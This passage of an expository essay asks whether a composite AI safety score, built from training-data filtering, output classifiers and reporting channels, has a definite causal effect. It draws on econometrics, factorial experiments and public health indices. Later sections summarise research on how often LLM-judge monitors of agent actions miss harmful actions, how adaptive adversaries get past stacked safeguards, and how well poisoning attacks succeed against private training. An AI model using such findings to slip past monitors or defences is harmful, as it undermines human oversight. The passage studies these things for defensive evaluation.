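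The lottery's winners might have 0.2 more filtering and 0.2 more reporting than the losers, which gives an estimate of (1.2 + 0.2)/0.4 = 3.5. A lottery for reporting channels alone would have given 1. Both would be valid experiments, but they would test different changes to a company. Economists know that two instruments can give different answers because they influence different people, but here the answers would differ even if all companies were identical.

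Similarly, quarter of birth adds time at the end of secondary school. The resulting estimate may be a good guide to the effect of raising the school-leaving age, but there is little reason to apply it to an extra year of kindergarten.

### When the estimate fits the policy

The regulator wants to know the effect of a point under its own allocation rule, and the instrument estimates the effect under another. Tsao and colleagues identify two conditions under which the numbers agree. One is that the weights are proportional to the components' effects, in which case the make-up of a point doesn't matter and every rule gives the same answer. The other is that the policy adds the components in the same proportions as the instrument does:

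rⱼ = dⱼ / (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) for every j

They call this an instrument-tuned intervention and consider it highly contrived. That seems right for quarter of birth or the savings rate, since no government is likely to reproduce the mix of changes they cause. It is less contrived for the lottery, because if the regulator later gave every company the same subsidy, companies would probably use it much as the winners did.

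When neither condition holds, the policy's effect minus the estimate is the sum, over all components, of

(bⱼ − c × wⱼ) × (rⱼ − dⱼ/(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ))

for any number c. A component adds nothing to the gap if it prevents c incidents per point, or if the policy and the instrument use it to the same extent. The two conditions can therefore share the work, with some components meeting one and the rest meeting the other. The numbers can also agree by accident. A policy that builds each point from one-sixth filtering and five-sixths classifier prevents 3.5 incidents too, although it has little in common with the subsidy. If filtering turned out to prevent 5 incidents instead of 6, the match would disappear.

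An instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of a one-point rise can differ greatly from the effect of a policy that raises the total by one point. Tsao and colleagues simulate a total with two components, an instrument that raises both equally, and a policy that adds two units of the first for every unit it removes from the second. The second component has an effect of 2 per unit. If the first has an effect of 4, the policy's effect is 6 but the estimate is 3. If the first has an effect of −1, the policy's effect is −4 but the estimate is 0.5, which has the wrong sign. Collecting more data doesn't correct these errors, because the estimate converges to 3 or 0.5 rather than to the policy's effect.

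Someone who sees only the total can't detect the problem with a single instrument. In linear models with normally distributed errors, a total with unequal components produces the same data as a single treatment whose instrument also affects the outcome directly. With two instruments, researchers can use the Sargan test, which checks whether both instruments give the same estimate. The subsidy lottery and the lottery for reporting channels would give estimates of 3.5 and 1, which would show that a point has no single effect. But two instruments that raise the components in the same proportions give the same estimate even if the components have very different effects.

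The test also needs instruments that strongly affect the treatment. In simulations with 1,000 observations each, it worked well when both instruments were strong. When even one was weak, it rarely detected unequal effects at the 1 percent significance level.

An instrument that changes only one component is easier to interpret. For example, a lottery that assigns classifiers would estimate a classifier's effect per point it adds to the score, whatever else the score counts. This is less than the regulator asked for, but the regulator could combine several such estimates to predict the effect of any allocation rule, as long as the mitigations don't change each other's effects.

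### The effect of money

The effect of a dollar is the sum, over all components, of

(incidents prevented per unit of component j) × (units of component j that the dollar adds)

The first factor depends on the mitigation, and the second on prices and on the company's decisions. Suppose the three mitigations have the following costs:

| Mitigation | Cost of full adoption | Incidents prevented per point | Incidents prevented per $1 million |
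|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | $6 million | 6 | 1 |
| Classifier | $1 million | 3 | 3 |
| Reporting channel | $0.5 million | 1 | 2 |

Filtering prevents the most incidents per point and the fewest per dollar. The reporting channel is the cheapest way to start raising the score, but a company that wants to prevent as many incidents as possible with its first million dollars will buy a classifier.

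The response to money can be negative for some components. With these prices, half a classifier costs as much as a reporting channel, so the third policy in the first table describes a company that has to open a channel within a fixed budget. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, discuss the same difficulty with the hours in a day. Someone who exercises more must work, sleep or do something else less, so the health effect of the extra exercise can't be separated from the effect of what it replaced. An outside grant may not avoid this, because a company that receives money for one mitigation may move its own money elsewhere. Some of the money may also add no mitigation, for example if companies compete for the same few engineers and drive up their pay.

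A fixed allocation rule removes the ambiguity even though the mitigations have different effects. If 60 percent of every extra dollar goes to filtering, 30 percent to the classifier and 10 percent to the channel, a million dollars prevents

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.7 incidents

This remains true until the classifier is complete, at about $3.3 million. The 1.7 is an ordinary causal effect, but it depends on the rule and the prices as well as on the mitigations. If classifiers cost half as much, the same rule would prevent 2.6 incidents per million.

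### Hicks's composite commodity

Economists have long had to justify treating many goods as one. The best-known justification is a theorem that John Hicks published in 1939. Under this theorem, an economist can treat spending on a group of goods as a single good if their prices always rise and fall in proportion.

Suppose an apple always costs twice as much as a pear. If we count each apple as two units of fruit and each pear as one, a shopper's spending on fruit is the number of units times the price of a pear. For any number of units, the shopper picks the mix of apples and pears they like best. To predict how they will divide their money between fruit and everything else, an economist needs to know only the price of a unit, not the mix.

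Hicks's condition fixes relative prices but allows people to buy the goods in different proportions. A shopper may buy mostly pears when poor and mostly apples when rich. The theorem works because the shopper chooses the mix and the model describes the shopper's own satisfaction.

If the costs of filtering, classifiers and reporting channels rose and fell in proportion, an economist could treat a company's safety budget as one good when predicting how much the company would spend. That wouldn't mean each dollar prevents the same number of incidents. Incidents mostly harm other people, and a company may choose its mitigations partly to please customers or journalists. The budget would have a stable effect on harm only if the mix of mitigations stayed the same or the company chose it with that harm in mind.

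The condition that prices move in proportion is also strict. Computing may well get cheaper while salaries rise, which would lower the price of a classifier relative to a reporting channel. Lewbel (1996) weakened the condition to let relative prices vary, as long as the departures from proportionality are well-behaved errors. This makes the theorem a more realistic description of what people buy, but it doesn't establish how those purchases affect anyone else.

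### Raising everything together

Some researchers choose an allocation rule and state it openly, as Keil, Buckley and colleagues (2019) do for mixtures of pollutants in *A quantile-based g-computation approach to addressing the effects of exposure mixtures*. They start from a popular method that combines several exposures into a weighted index and estimates the effect of one unit of the index. They object that the method assumes no two exposures affect the outcome in opposite directions, and that an "index effect" doesn't correspond to anything in the real world.

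Their alternative, quantile g-computation, estimates the effect of raising every exposure by one quantile at the same time. In the simplest case, a researcher

1. replaces each person's level of each exposure with 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on which quarter of the sample it falls in
2. regresses the outcome on these numbers and on any confounders
3. adds up the coefficients of the exposures

The sum of the coefficients is the effect of moving everyone up one quartile on every exposure at once. The method allows some coefficients to be positive and others negative. Interpreting the sum causally still requires that there is no unmeasured confounding and that the regression model is correct.

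When exposures have nonlinear effects or interact, the sum of their coefficients no longer equals their joint effect. In that case, Keil and colleagues fit a more flexible model, use it to predict the outcome with all exposures at 0, all at 1 and so on, and fit a curve to the predictions. *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* criticises the basic version for assuming simple additive effects, and notes that researchers who relax this assumption have to guess which interactions to include. On a test dataset with seven exposures, the basic version gave positive coefficients that sum to 6.28 and negative ones that sum to −3.68. The joint effect is therefore 2.60, but a policy that changed only the exposures with positive coefficients would have more than twice that effect.

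If all three mitigations in the example rise together, each point consists of a third of each mitigation and prevents 3.33 incidents. This assumption would suit a regulator who planned to require every company to improve on every item. It would be a poor guide to what companies do when they choose for themselves, because the reporting channel is much cheaper than filtering.

Air pollution has the same problem. Keil and colleagues note that governments reduce particulate matter by acting on its sources, which also emit other pollutants. Coal-fired power plants produce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, while cars contribute to ozone and carbon monoxide. Closing a power plant and restricting traffic could therefore reduce particulates by the same amount but have different effects on health. Quantile g-computation has a clear rule, which is to change every pollutant by one quantile at once.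 Neither policy would do exactly that, so researchers still have to check whether the rule resembles the policy they are studying.

### Averages across companies

A government might, for example, set a target of raising an industry's average safety spending by a million dollars per company. That target would not specify which companies spend more or what they buy.

Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves exactly when changing an average has a definite effect. The theorem is about averages over geographical zones, but a zone could equally be an industry. It assumes that each unit's outcome depends linearly on its own exposure and not on anyone else's. Let wᵢ be the weight of unit i in the average, bᵢ its effect per unit of exposure and zᵢ the change in its exposure. The effect is well defined if and only if there is a single number b such that

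w₁b₁z₁ + … + wₙbₙzₙ = b × (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)

for every permitted change. If any change is permitted, all units must have the same effect. If the only permitted change is to raise everyone by the same amount, the effect is always well defined, and b is the weighted average of the individual effects.

If two changes shift the average exposure by the same amount, the difference between them is a change that leaves the average exposure unchanged. For the two changes to have the same effect on the average outcome, this difference must also leave the average outcome unchanged, and the equation guarantees that it does.

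Huang gives an example with two units of equal weight, one with an effect of 2 and the other with none. They could be two companies, where the first prevents two incidents per million dollars spent and the second prevents none, perhaps because its products are harmless. Average spending can rise by a million dollars in several ways. If both companies spend a million more, they prevent an average of one incident per company. If only the first spends more, it must spend two million, which prevents four incidents, or an average of two per company. If only the second spends more, the average is zero.

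The same algebra applies to the components of a safety score, except that for a point to have a definite effect, the components' effects must be proportional to their weights rather than equal. The theorem requires equal effects because its outcome is an average with the same weights as the exposure, whereas the number of incidents at a company isn't weighted like its score. If companies may only add multiples of one fixed recipe, a point always has a definite effect. The "only if" part of the condition requires that companies can combine and rescale the permitted changes freely, so it doesn't cover yes/no mitigations, such as those with weights of 100, 10 and 1.

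Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, reach a similar result for components that affect several outcomes. A model of the averages agrees with the detailed model if every component has the same total effect across all the outcomes. For example, suppose filtering prevents four leaks of dangerous information, while a classifier prevents one such leak and three cases of fraud. Each prevents four incidents in total, so the average of the two components still has a definite effect on average harm. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that such results hold for a particular set of interventions and may fail for a larger set.

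### Confounding that comes from the policy

*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that the choice of rule can even determine whether a relationship counts as confounded. Two identical shops each sell a $10 product and a $2 product, and want to know how the total number of items sold affects revenue. Each shop typically sells 100 of the first product and 300 of the second. Sales of the two products vary independently and by the same amount from day to day, so an extra item is equally likely to be either product, and a regression of revenue on total items sold gives $6 per item.

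The owner of the first shop changes total sales by reproducing the mix usually seen at the new total, and finds that an extra item does bring in $6. The other owner leaves sales of the first product alone and advertises the second until the shop reaches the new total. An extra item then brings in only $2, so the regression seems to have been confounded, even though nothing confounds the relationship between either product's sales and its revenue. If a shop instead started selling to a new country whose customers have the same tastes, sales of both products would rise by the same percentage, and an extra item would bring in the average price, $4.

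A regulator could easily make the second owner's mistake. Suppose a policy prevents fewer incidents per point than past data suggested. The regulator might conclude that safer companies differed in some hidden way, when the policy may have produced a different mix of mitigations. Adjusting for company size or risk wouldn't correct for that. The reverse can also happen. Zhu and colleagues show that some ways of changing the total reproduce the observed relationship even when real confounding affects the components. So a policy result that matches past data doesn't prove that the data were free of confounding.

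Even the direction of causation between two averages can depend on who acts. To adapt an abstract example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, suppose that better staff training leads to more reporting of problems at one company, while more reporting leads to better training at another. Someone who improves training at the first company sees average reporting rise and concludes that training causes reporting. Someone who encourages reporting at the second concludes the opposite. Both are right about the effects of their own actions, but the two averages have no causal order independent of the available actions.

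### Safety spending in economic models

Economic models of AI risk often represent safety with one number. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk as a function of the share of national income that society spends on reducing it. He concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year could be justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

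The simplification lets Jones compare the cost of spending with the value people place on their own survival, without listing mitigations. The simplification is reasonable if "spending" means spending in the most effective way. With the prices above, the first $1 million would buy a classifier and prevent 3 incidents, the next $500,000 would buy a reporting channel and prevent 1, and another $6 million would buy filtering and prevent 6. Returns diminish even though each mitigation has a constant effect, because the mitigations that prevent the most incidents per dollar come first.

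How a small change in spending is divided among mitigations might not matter much. Suppose each mitigation has smoothly diminishing returns and a company divides its budget to prevent as much harm as possible. The last dollar spent on each mitigation it funds must then prevent the same amount of harm, since otherwise the company could prevent more by moving a dollar from one to another. A small additional sum would therefore have nearly the same effect whichever of these mitigations it funded.

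The recommended budget can depend on the order in which a company buys mitigations. Suppose preventing an incident is worth $600,000. A company that buys in the best order should spend $1.5 million on the classifier and the channel, which prevents harm worth $2.4 million, and stop there. A company that would buy filtering first, then the channel, then the classifier should spend nothing, because no budget would prevent enough harm to cover its cost. If this company were given the $1.5 million budget calculated for the best order, it would spend the money on filtering and prevent harm worth $900,000.

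*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, a single number between 0 and 1. A team's chance of winning depends on its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. In the model, competition can push teams to take risks, and this can get worse when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

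In this model, one unit of safety both slows a team down and reduces the danger. This requires every mitigation to have the same ratio of delay to protection, or every team to adopt the same bundle for a given delay. But filtering might hold up training for months, while a reporting channel might delay a team very little. A rule requiring reporting channels would then make the winner somewhat safer without affecting the race. The model can't represent such a rule. Its account of why rivals skimp on safety could still be right for mitigations that cause delay, but it can't be used to calculate how much danger a particular requirement would remove.

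## Mitigations that change each other's effects

In the running example, a classifier prevents three incidents a year whether or not the company also filters its training data. This is unlikely in practice, because filtering can prevent some of the harmful outputs that the classifier would otherwise have blocked.

Suppose instead that a company with no mitigations would send users 100 harmful outputs a year. Filtering lets 40 percent of them through, the classifier 50 percent and the reporting channel 90 percent. The three work independently, so the classifier stops half of whatever reaches it.

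| Bundle | Score | Harmful outputs left | Harmful outputs prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Filtering | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Classifier | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Reporting channel | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Filtering and classifier | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Filtering and reporting channel | 2 | 36 | 64 |
| Classifier and reporting channel | 2 | 45 | 55 |
| All three | 3 | 18 | 82 |

On its own, the classifier stops 50 of 100 harmful outputs. At a company that already uses filtering, it stops 20, because filtering leaves only 40. No weighted sum can match the last column. Weights of 60, 50 and 10 would be correct for companies with one mitigation, but for a company with both filtering and a classifier, they add up to 110 outputs prevented out of 100.

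### Counting in halvings

A company with all three mitigations is left with 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18 outputs. Logarithms turn products into sums, so a weighted sum can still work if it counts proportional reductions. A mitigation that lets through a share q gets a weight of log₂(1/q), which is the number of times it halves the harm. The classifier gets 1 point, filtering 1.32 and the reporting channel 0.15. The total is 2.47 points, and halving 100 outputs 2.47 times leaves 18.

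With these weights, each extra point halves the harmful outputs whichever mitigation it comes from, so a point is a causal dose for the proportional change in harm. The number of harmful outputs a point prevents still depends on the company's starting score. Out of an initial 100, the first point prevents 50 and the second prevents 25.

Partial adoption should also be scored on a logarithmic scale. If a classifier catches half of the harmful outputs it checks but runs on only a random half of all outputs, 75 percent of the harmful ones get through. At one point per halving, this partial adoption adds 0.42 points, and extending the classifier to the other half adds 0.58.

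### Layers that miss the same cases

All this depends on the mitigations failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, it is one in ten, the same as for a single technique. A log score would give the ten techniques the same total in both cases. Dung and Mai compare seven real alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that they share many ways of failing.

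For two layers that let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to show how far a stack of safeguards falls short of the independent case. For filtering and the classifier it gives the following:

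| Correlation between failures | Harmful outputs left by both | Stopped by the classifier after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.82 (the maximum) | 40 | 0 |

Failures can be correlated just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of the 100 harmful outputs are easy to prevent and half are hard. Filtering lets through 20 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones, which is still 40 percent overall. The classifier lets through 20 percent of the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones, which is still 50 percent overall. If the two work independently within each half, 2 easy outputs and 24 hard ones get past both, for a total of 26 instead of the 20 expected if they worked independently across all 100.

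Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured overlaps of this kind among automatic checks on the actions of AI agents. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4 percent of these actions and one judge missed 10.5 percent. Only 1.3 percent got past both, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5 percent, 5.2 percent got past both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent errors.

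Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric-mean miss rate. Any two judges counted as between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules and one judge counted as between 1.80 and 2.13. A score that gave every check its full log weight would therefore be about right for the rules and a judge, but too high for two judges.

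A check can improve on its own without helping the bundle catch more. An extra pack of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, on a stricter count that treats referrals to a human as misses, but the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. These results come from a fixed set of test actions, and the overlaps could differ if someone were trying to evade the checks.

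Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on two language models, using 100 harmful requests and an adversary that adapted to each safeguard. They recorded which requests succeeded against each one. On the main model, the successes in two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Much of the association between safeguards came from some requests being easier than others. Accounting for this removed 71 percent of the association among pairs that didn't include the guard model, a separate model that screens prompts and responses.

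The unwanted effects of safeguards don't combine simply either. Based on the safeguards' separate results, the full stack would be expected to refuse 60 percent of harmless requests, but it refused 83 percent.

### Mitigations that need each other

Two mitigations are redundant if together they prevent less harm than the sum of what each prevents alone, and synergistic if they prevent more. Their interaction is the amount they prevent together minus that sum. For filtering and the classifier, it is 80 − 60 − 50 = −30 outputs, so they look redundant. On the log scale, their interaction is zero because each reduces harm by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. Whether mitigations interact can therefore depend on the scale used to measure harm.

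A threshold is an extreme kind of synergy, in which one mitigation works only if another is present. Suppose a company can install software that flags suspicious outputs and hire staff to review the flags. Neither prevents any harm alone, because the software only flags outputs and the staff review only what it flags. Together they stop 30 of the 100 harmful outputs.

If each mitigation in the pair is worth a point, adding the first prevents no harmful outputs and adding the second prevents 30. Taking the logarithm of the number of harmful outputs doesn't help, because the first mitigation leaves that number unchanged. One solution is to count the pair as a single component. Another is to use the geometric mean of the two, which is zero when either is missing. That property made the geometric mean unsuitable for the three original mitigations, but it suits this pair.

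### Factorial experiments

A researcher can find out which of these patterns holds by running a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of mitigations. Three mitigations require eight arms, one for each bundle in the first table. Each mitigation is present in four of the arms.

A mitigation's main effect is the difference in average outcome between those two sets of arms. For the classifier, the averages are

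without it: (100 + 40 + 90 + 36)/4 = 66.5 harmful outputs

with it: (50 + 20 + 45 + 18)/4 = 33.25 harmful outputs

so its main effect is to prevent 33.25. The main effects of filtering and the reporting channel are 42.75 and 5.25. With ten companies per arm, each of these estimates compares 40 companies with 40 others, and the whole experiment needs only 80. Three separate experiments of the same size would need 240.

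The 33.25 is the equally weighted average of the 50, 20, 45 and 18 outputs that the classifier stops in four situations. A company that already filters should expect the classifier to stop 20 outputs without a reporting channel or 18 with one. The experiment can show how the classifier's effect depends on the other mitigations by measuring interactions. The classifier stops an average of 47.5 outputs without filtering and 19 with it, a difference of 28.5. A three-way interaction measures how much a two-way interaction changes when the third mitigation is present. The interaction between filtering and the classifier is −30 without a reporting channel and −27 with one, so the three-way interaction is 3.

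Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. An interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half the companies, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect therefore takes four times as many companies.

The number of arms also doubles with each new mitigation, reaching 1,024 with ten. A fractional factorial design saves money by running only some of them. With three mitigations, a researcher could run just four arms: filtering alone, the classifier alone, the reporting channel alone, and all three together. Each mitigation is still in half the arms. But the two arms with the reporting channel average (90 + 18)/2 = 54 harmful outputs, and the two without it average (40 + 50)/2 = 45, so the channel appears to add 9 harmful outputs.

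This happens because the design can't separate the channel's main effect from the interaction between filtering and the classifier. The only arm with both filtering and the classifier also has a channel, so the estimate of the channel's effect includes their redundancy. Taking logarithms of the outcomes removes the interaction, and the same four arms then give the correct answer, that the channel lets 90 percent through. A fractional design relies on the assumption that the interactions it ignores are small.

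The behavioural scientist Linda Collins made factorial experiments part of a broader procedure, the multiphase optimisation strategy. *Development of a multicomponent implementation strategy to reduce upper gastrointestinal bleeding risk* explains what it replaces. Researchers used to assemble most multicomponent programmes from theory and then test the whole package in one trial. Collins's strategy has three phases:

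1. In preparation, researchers choose candidate components and run pilot work.
2. In optimisation, they test the candidates in randomised experiments, often factorial or fractional ones.
3. In evaluation, they test the package they have assembled from the results.

*Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* stresses that a candidate component may be left out of the final package, and that the decision depends on cost as well as performance. *Optimizing Intervention Components of a Preventive Stress Management mHealth Intervention* applies the strategy to an app for health care workers with five candidate components, including journaling and stress education, which gives 32 possible combinations. A regulator could use the same procedure to decide which mitigations a safety score should count, but it would need either many more companies than the AI industry has or a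 way to run the experiment inside companies.

### Combining trials of different bundles

Often no single trial covers all the bundles, but several trials each cover some. The simplest way to pool such trials is to label every bundle "active" or "control" and average the results. According to *A review of methods for addressing components of interventions in meta-analysis*, this can show whether active bundles work on average but not which components are responsible.

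Component network meta-analysis is meant to separate the effects of a bundle's components. *Network meta‐analysis of multicomponent interventions* (Rücker, Petropoulou and Schwarzer, 2019) describes an additive version, in which a bundle's effect is the sum of its components' effects, so components that appear in both arms of a trial cancel out. Suppose that in one trial, filtering lets through 40 percent of the harmful outputs that occur without it. In another, adding a reporting channel to a classifier reduces harmful outputs from 50 to 45, or by 10 percent. Adding the two effects on the log scale gives a prediction that filtering and a channel together would let 36 percent through, although neither trial tested that bundle.

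*Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, for example, estimates how much each component of the therapy adds to a patient's improvement, assuming the components don't interact. It then adds up the effects of the components that appear to work and checks whether the total, compared with usual care, is large enough to matter to patients. That total is a prediction of the package's effect, and it can be too high if the components are redundant.

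Researchers can partly check for interactions. *Psychosocial interventions for military personnel with PTSD*, the protocol for a planned review, proposes checking whether a component has the same effect in trials that test it alone and in trials that add it to something else. In the example, a classifier prevents 50 outputs alone and 20 when added to filtering, so an additive model of counts would fail this check. An additive model of logarithms would pass because the classifier halves harm in both cases.

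If additivity fails, the researcher can add interactions to the model, but there may be too many to choose from. Ten components have 45 possible pairwise interactions and 1,013 in total, including those among larger groups. *Bayesian models for aggregate and individual patient data component network meta‐analysis* offers methods for picking out the prominent ones. These methods can also use prior information about which interactions are likely, which would be useful where trials are scarce.

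### Putting every component in one regression

Without trials, one could regress incidents on all the components at once instead of on the score, so that the data determine the weights. If the eight bundles were equally common and companies had them at random, the coefficients would be the main effects from the full factorial experiment. But companies choose their bundles, and some bundles may not exist, so observational data can resemble a fractional design. If companies had only the four bundles in the fractional design, the estimated effect of a reporting channel would be 9 additional harmful outputs.

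Adjusting for differences between companies can also introduce contamination bias, even when mitigations don't interact. Contamination bias means that the coefficient on one treatment includes some of the effects of the others. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) shows that this generally happens when a regression includes several treatments and ordinary control variables.

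In one example, two schools of equal size randomly assign pupils to a small class, a regular class with a teaching aide, or a regular class without one.

| | School 0 | School 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in small classes | 5% | 45% |
| Share with an aide | 45% | 45% |
| Share in ordinary classes | 50% | 10% |
| Effect of a small class | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of an aide | 0 | 1 |

Small classes have no effect on any student, but a regression of test scores on the two treatments and a school indicator estimates their effect at −0.47.

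A pupil with an aide cannot also be in a small class. In school 0, this barely changes a pupil's chance of being in a small class, because few pupils are in one anyway, but in school 1 it changes that chance a lot. The regression adjusts for a single average relationship between the treatments, which is wrong for both schools, so the small-class coefficient includes the aide's effect with a weight of about +0.93 in school 0 and −0.93 in school 1. The aide's effect is 0 in school 0 and 1 in school 1, so averaging over the schools gives (0.93 × 0 − 0.93 × 1)/2, or −0.47.

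The weights on the other treatment always sum to zero, so the bias disappears if aides work equally well in both schools. It also disappears if each school assigns the two treatments independently, which would require letting some pupils have both. Companies can have several mitigations, but they seldom choose them independently. If large companies tend to adopt classifiers and reporting channels together while small ones use one in place of the other, a classifier's coefficient can partly reflect differences in how well channels work at large and small companies.

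Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest three remedies. The first is to let each treatment's effect vary with the control variables and then average the effects, although this is imprecise when some treatments are rare in some groups. The second is to compare one treatment at a time with the untreated, leaving everyone else out. Each comparison then gives more weight to groups where it is easiest to make, so the estimated effects apply to different populations and aren't directly comparable. The third uses the same weights for all treatments and puts little weight on groups in which any treatment is rare.

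In real data the bias is often small. Project STAR, the Tennessee experiment behind the example, randomly assigned pupils within 79 schools. Among 5,868 kindergarten pupils, the usual regression estimates that small classes raised test scores by 5.36 percentile points and aides by 0.18. Contamination accounts for only 0.16 of the first estimate and −0.18 of the second. The effects varied a lot between schools, but this variation did not follow the contamination weights. If it had, the bias for small classes could have been as large as about 1.7 points.

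Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined nine studies. They found no evidence of contamination bias in the six experiments, but did find it in two of the three observational studies, which compared racial groups. Published safety scores are also observational, so the experimental results give little reason to think the scores are free of this bias.

Lack of data may be a greater obstacle than bias. To make fair comparisons, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to cut one observational study from 4,037 observations to 620 and one experiment from 132 to 73. Three mitigations and two company sizes already give 16 combinations to compare, more than the number of companies an AI safety index usually grades.

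### Experiments on AI defences

AI developers have an advantage over regulators here because they can test the same model with mitigations switched on and off. Early research on machine-learning defences looked mainly at side effects. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) surveyed defences that protect against one risk but change another. For example, training a model to resist deliberately altered inputs can make it easier for an outsider to work out whose data the model was trained on. They suggest that many of these side effects arise because defences change how much a model memorises. A defence can therefore have a positive weight in a score for one harm and a negative weight for another.

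Defences can also interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) tested 30 combinations. A method based on the reasons for conflicts correctly predicted whether 27 would work, compared with 18 for a simpler rule. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that the order in which developers edit a model, compress it and remove knowledge from it substantially changes the result. A list of components may therefore not be enough to describe a bundle.

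More recent experiments show that a mitigation's log weight can depend heavily on the threat. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested private training on a language model with three billion parameters. Private training limits the influence of any single training record. It protects people's data and can also protect against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful records in the training data.

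| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | Attack success without private training | With private training | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 5.7 |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 1.0 |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.02 |

An index that set the weight from the first row would greatly overstate the protection against a larger attack.

The best bundle can also depend on the threat. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested filtering and circuit-breaking, a later training step that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, separately and together. Filtering kept models largely ignorant of dangerous biology even after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, whereas such training quickly undid circuit-breaking. But filtered models could still use dangerous information that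 a user supplied, and circuit-breaking made this harder. The two mitigations complement each other because they fail in different situations, although no combination withstood further training and supplied information at once. Adding training on false information about biology had no convincing benefit and often increased the filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge.

Many experiments add safeguards in only one order. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) tested guards for an AI system that searches for information and writes reports. The system successfully handled 32.41 percent of harmful cases without guards, 45.06 percent with a guard on the user's request, 48.43 percent with another on the research plan, and 53.73 percent with all the guards. The first guard brought the largest gain, but there were more failures left to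 prevent when it was added than when the later guards were.

In the example with 100 harmful outputs, adding filtering, the classifier and the channel in that order prevents 60, 20 and 2. In the reverse order, the channel prevents 10, the classifier 45 and filtering 27. Both orders prevent 82 in total, but the classifier prevents more than twice as many in the second. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) searches over whole combinations of system prompts and content filters, so it doesn't have to divide the credit among them. It scores each combination on two kinds of attack, harm on ordinary requests, and delay.

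A mitigation that helps one model may not help another. *IH-Challenge* (2026) tested whether several additions, such as a second model that checks or rewrites responses, made models follow higher-priority instructions more reliably. For GPT-5-Mini-R, a small gain in reliability came with a larger loss of capability, and some additions made both worse.

Researchers sometimes call effects additive on weaker evidence than a causal dose requires. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models stayed safer when their original safety training used data unlike the data in later training. This held whichever later defence the researchers added, and they called the benefit additive. But helping alongside every defence doesn't make a mitigation's effect additive, because it may still help far more alongside some defences than others, as the classifier does in the example.

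*SameFact* (2026) tested for an interaction directly in a small factorial experiment. It gave six models pairs of tasks that differed in one safety-relevant fact, and measured how often that fact changed the model's decision. The experiment varied whether the prompt presented the decision as a safety checkpoint and which actions the model could choose. The checkpoint framing made every model more sensitive to the fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points. The effect of the available actions, and its interaction with the framing, differed across models.

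## What diet, adversity and policy scores show

Nobody can switch parts of a person's childhood or a country's laws on and off the way AI developers can with a model's safeguards. Public health researchers have often added up the components, treated the total as a dose, and examined the components separately later. They have done this with scores for diet, childhood adversity, firearm laws and COVID-19 restrictions, as well as with the index of social integration.

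### The Mediterranean diet

The Mediterranean diet score runs from 0 to 9, with one point for each of nine habits. Five points are for eating at least the median amount of vegetables, legumes, fruit and nuts, cereals, and fish. Two are for eating less than the median amount of meat and dairy. The other two are for a high ratio of monounsaturated to saturated fat, which mostly reflects olive oil, and for moderate drinking.

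Trichopoulou, Bamia and Trichopoulos (2009), in *Anatomy of Health Effects of Mediterranean Diet*, applied the score to 23,349 Greek adults who had no history of cancer, coronary heart disease or diabetes. Over an average of 8.5 years, 1,075 of them died. After adjustment for age, smoking, exercise, education and several other factors, people who scored two points higher had 0.864 times the mortality (95 percent interval 0.802 to 0.932), or about 7 percent lower mortality per point.

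The researchers then entered all nine habits into one regression. They also removed the habits from the score one at a time and calculated how much of the association disappeared. In the table, a ratio below 1 means people who earned the point had lower mortality.

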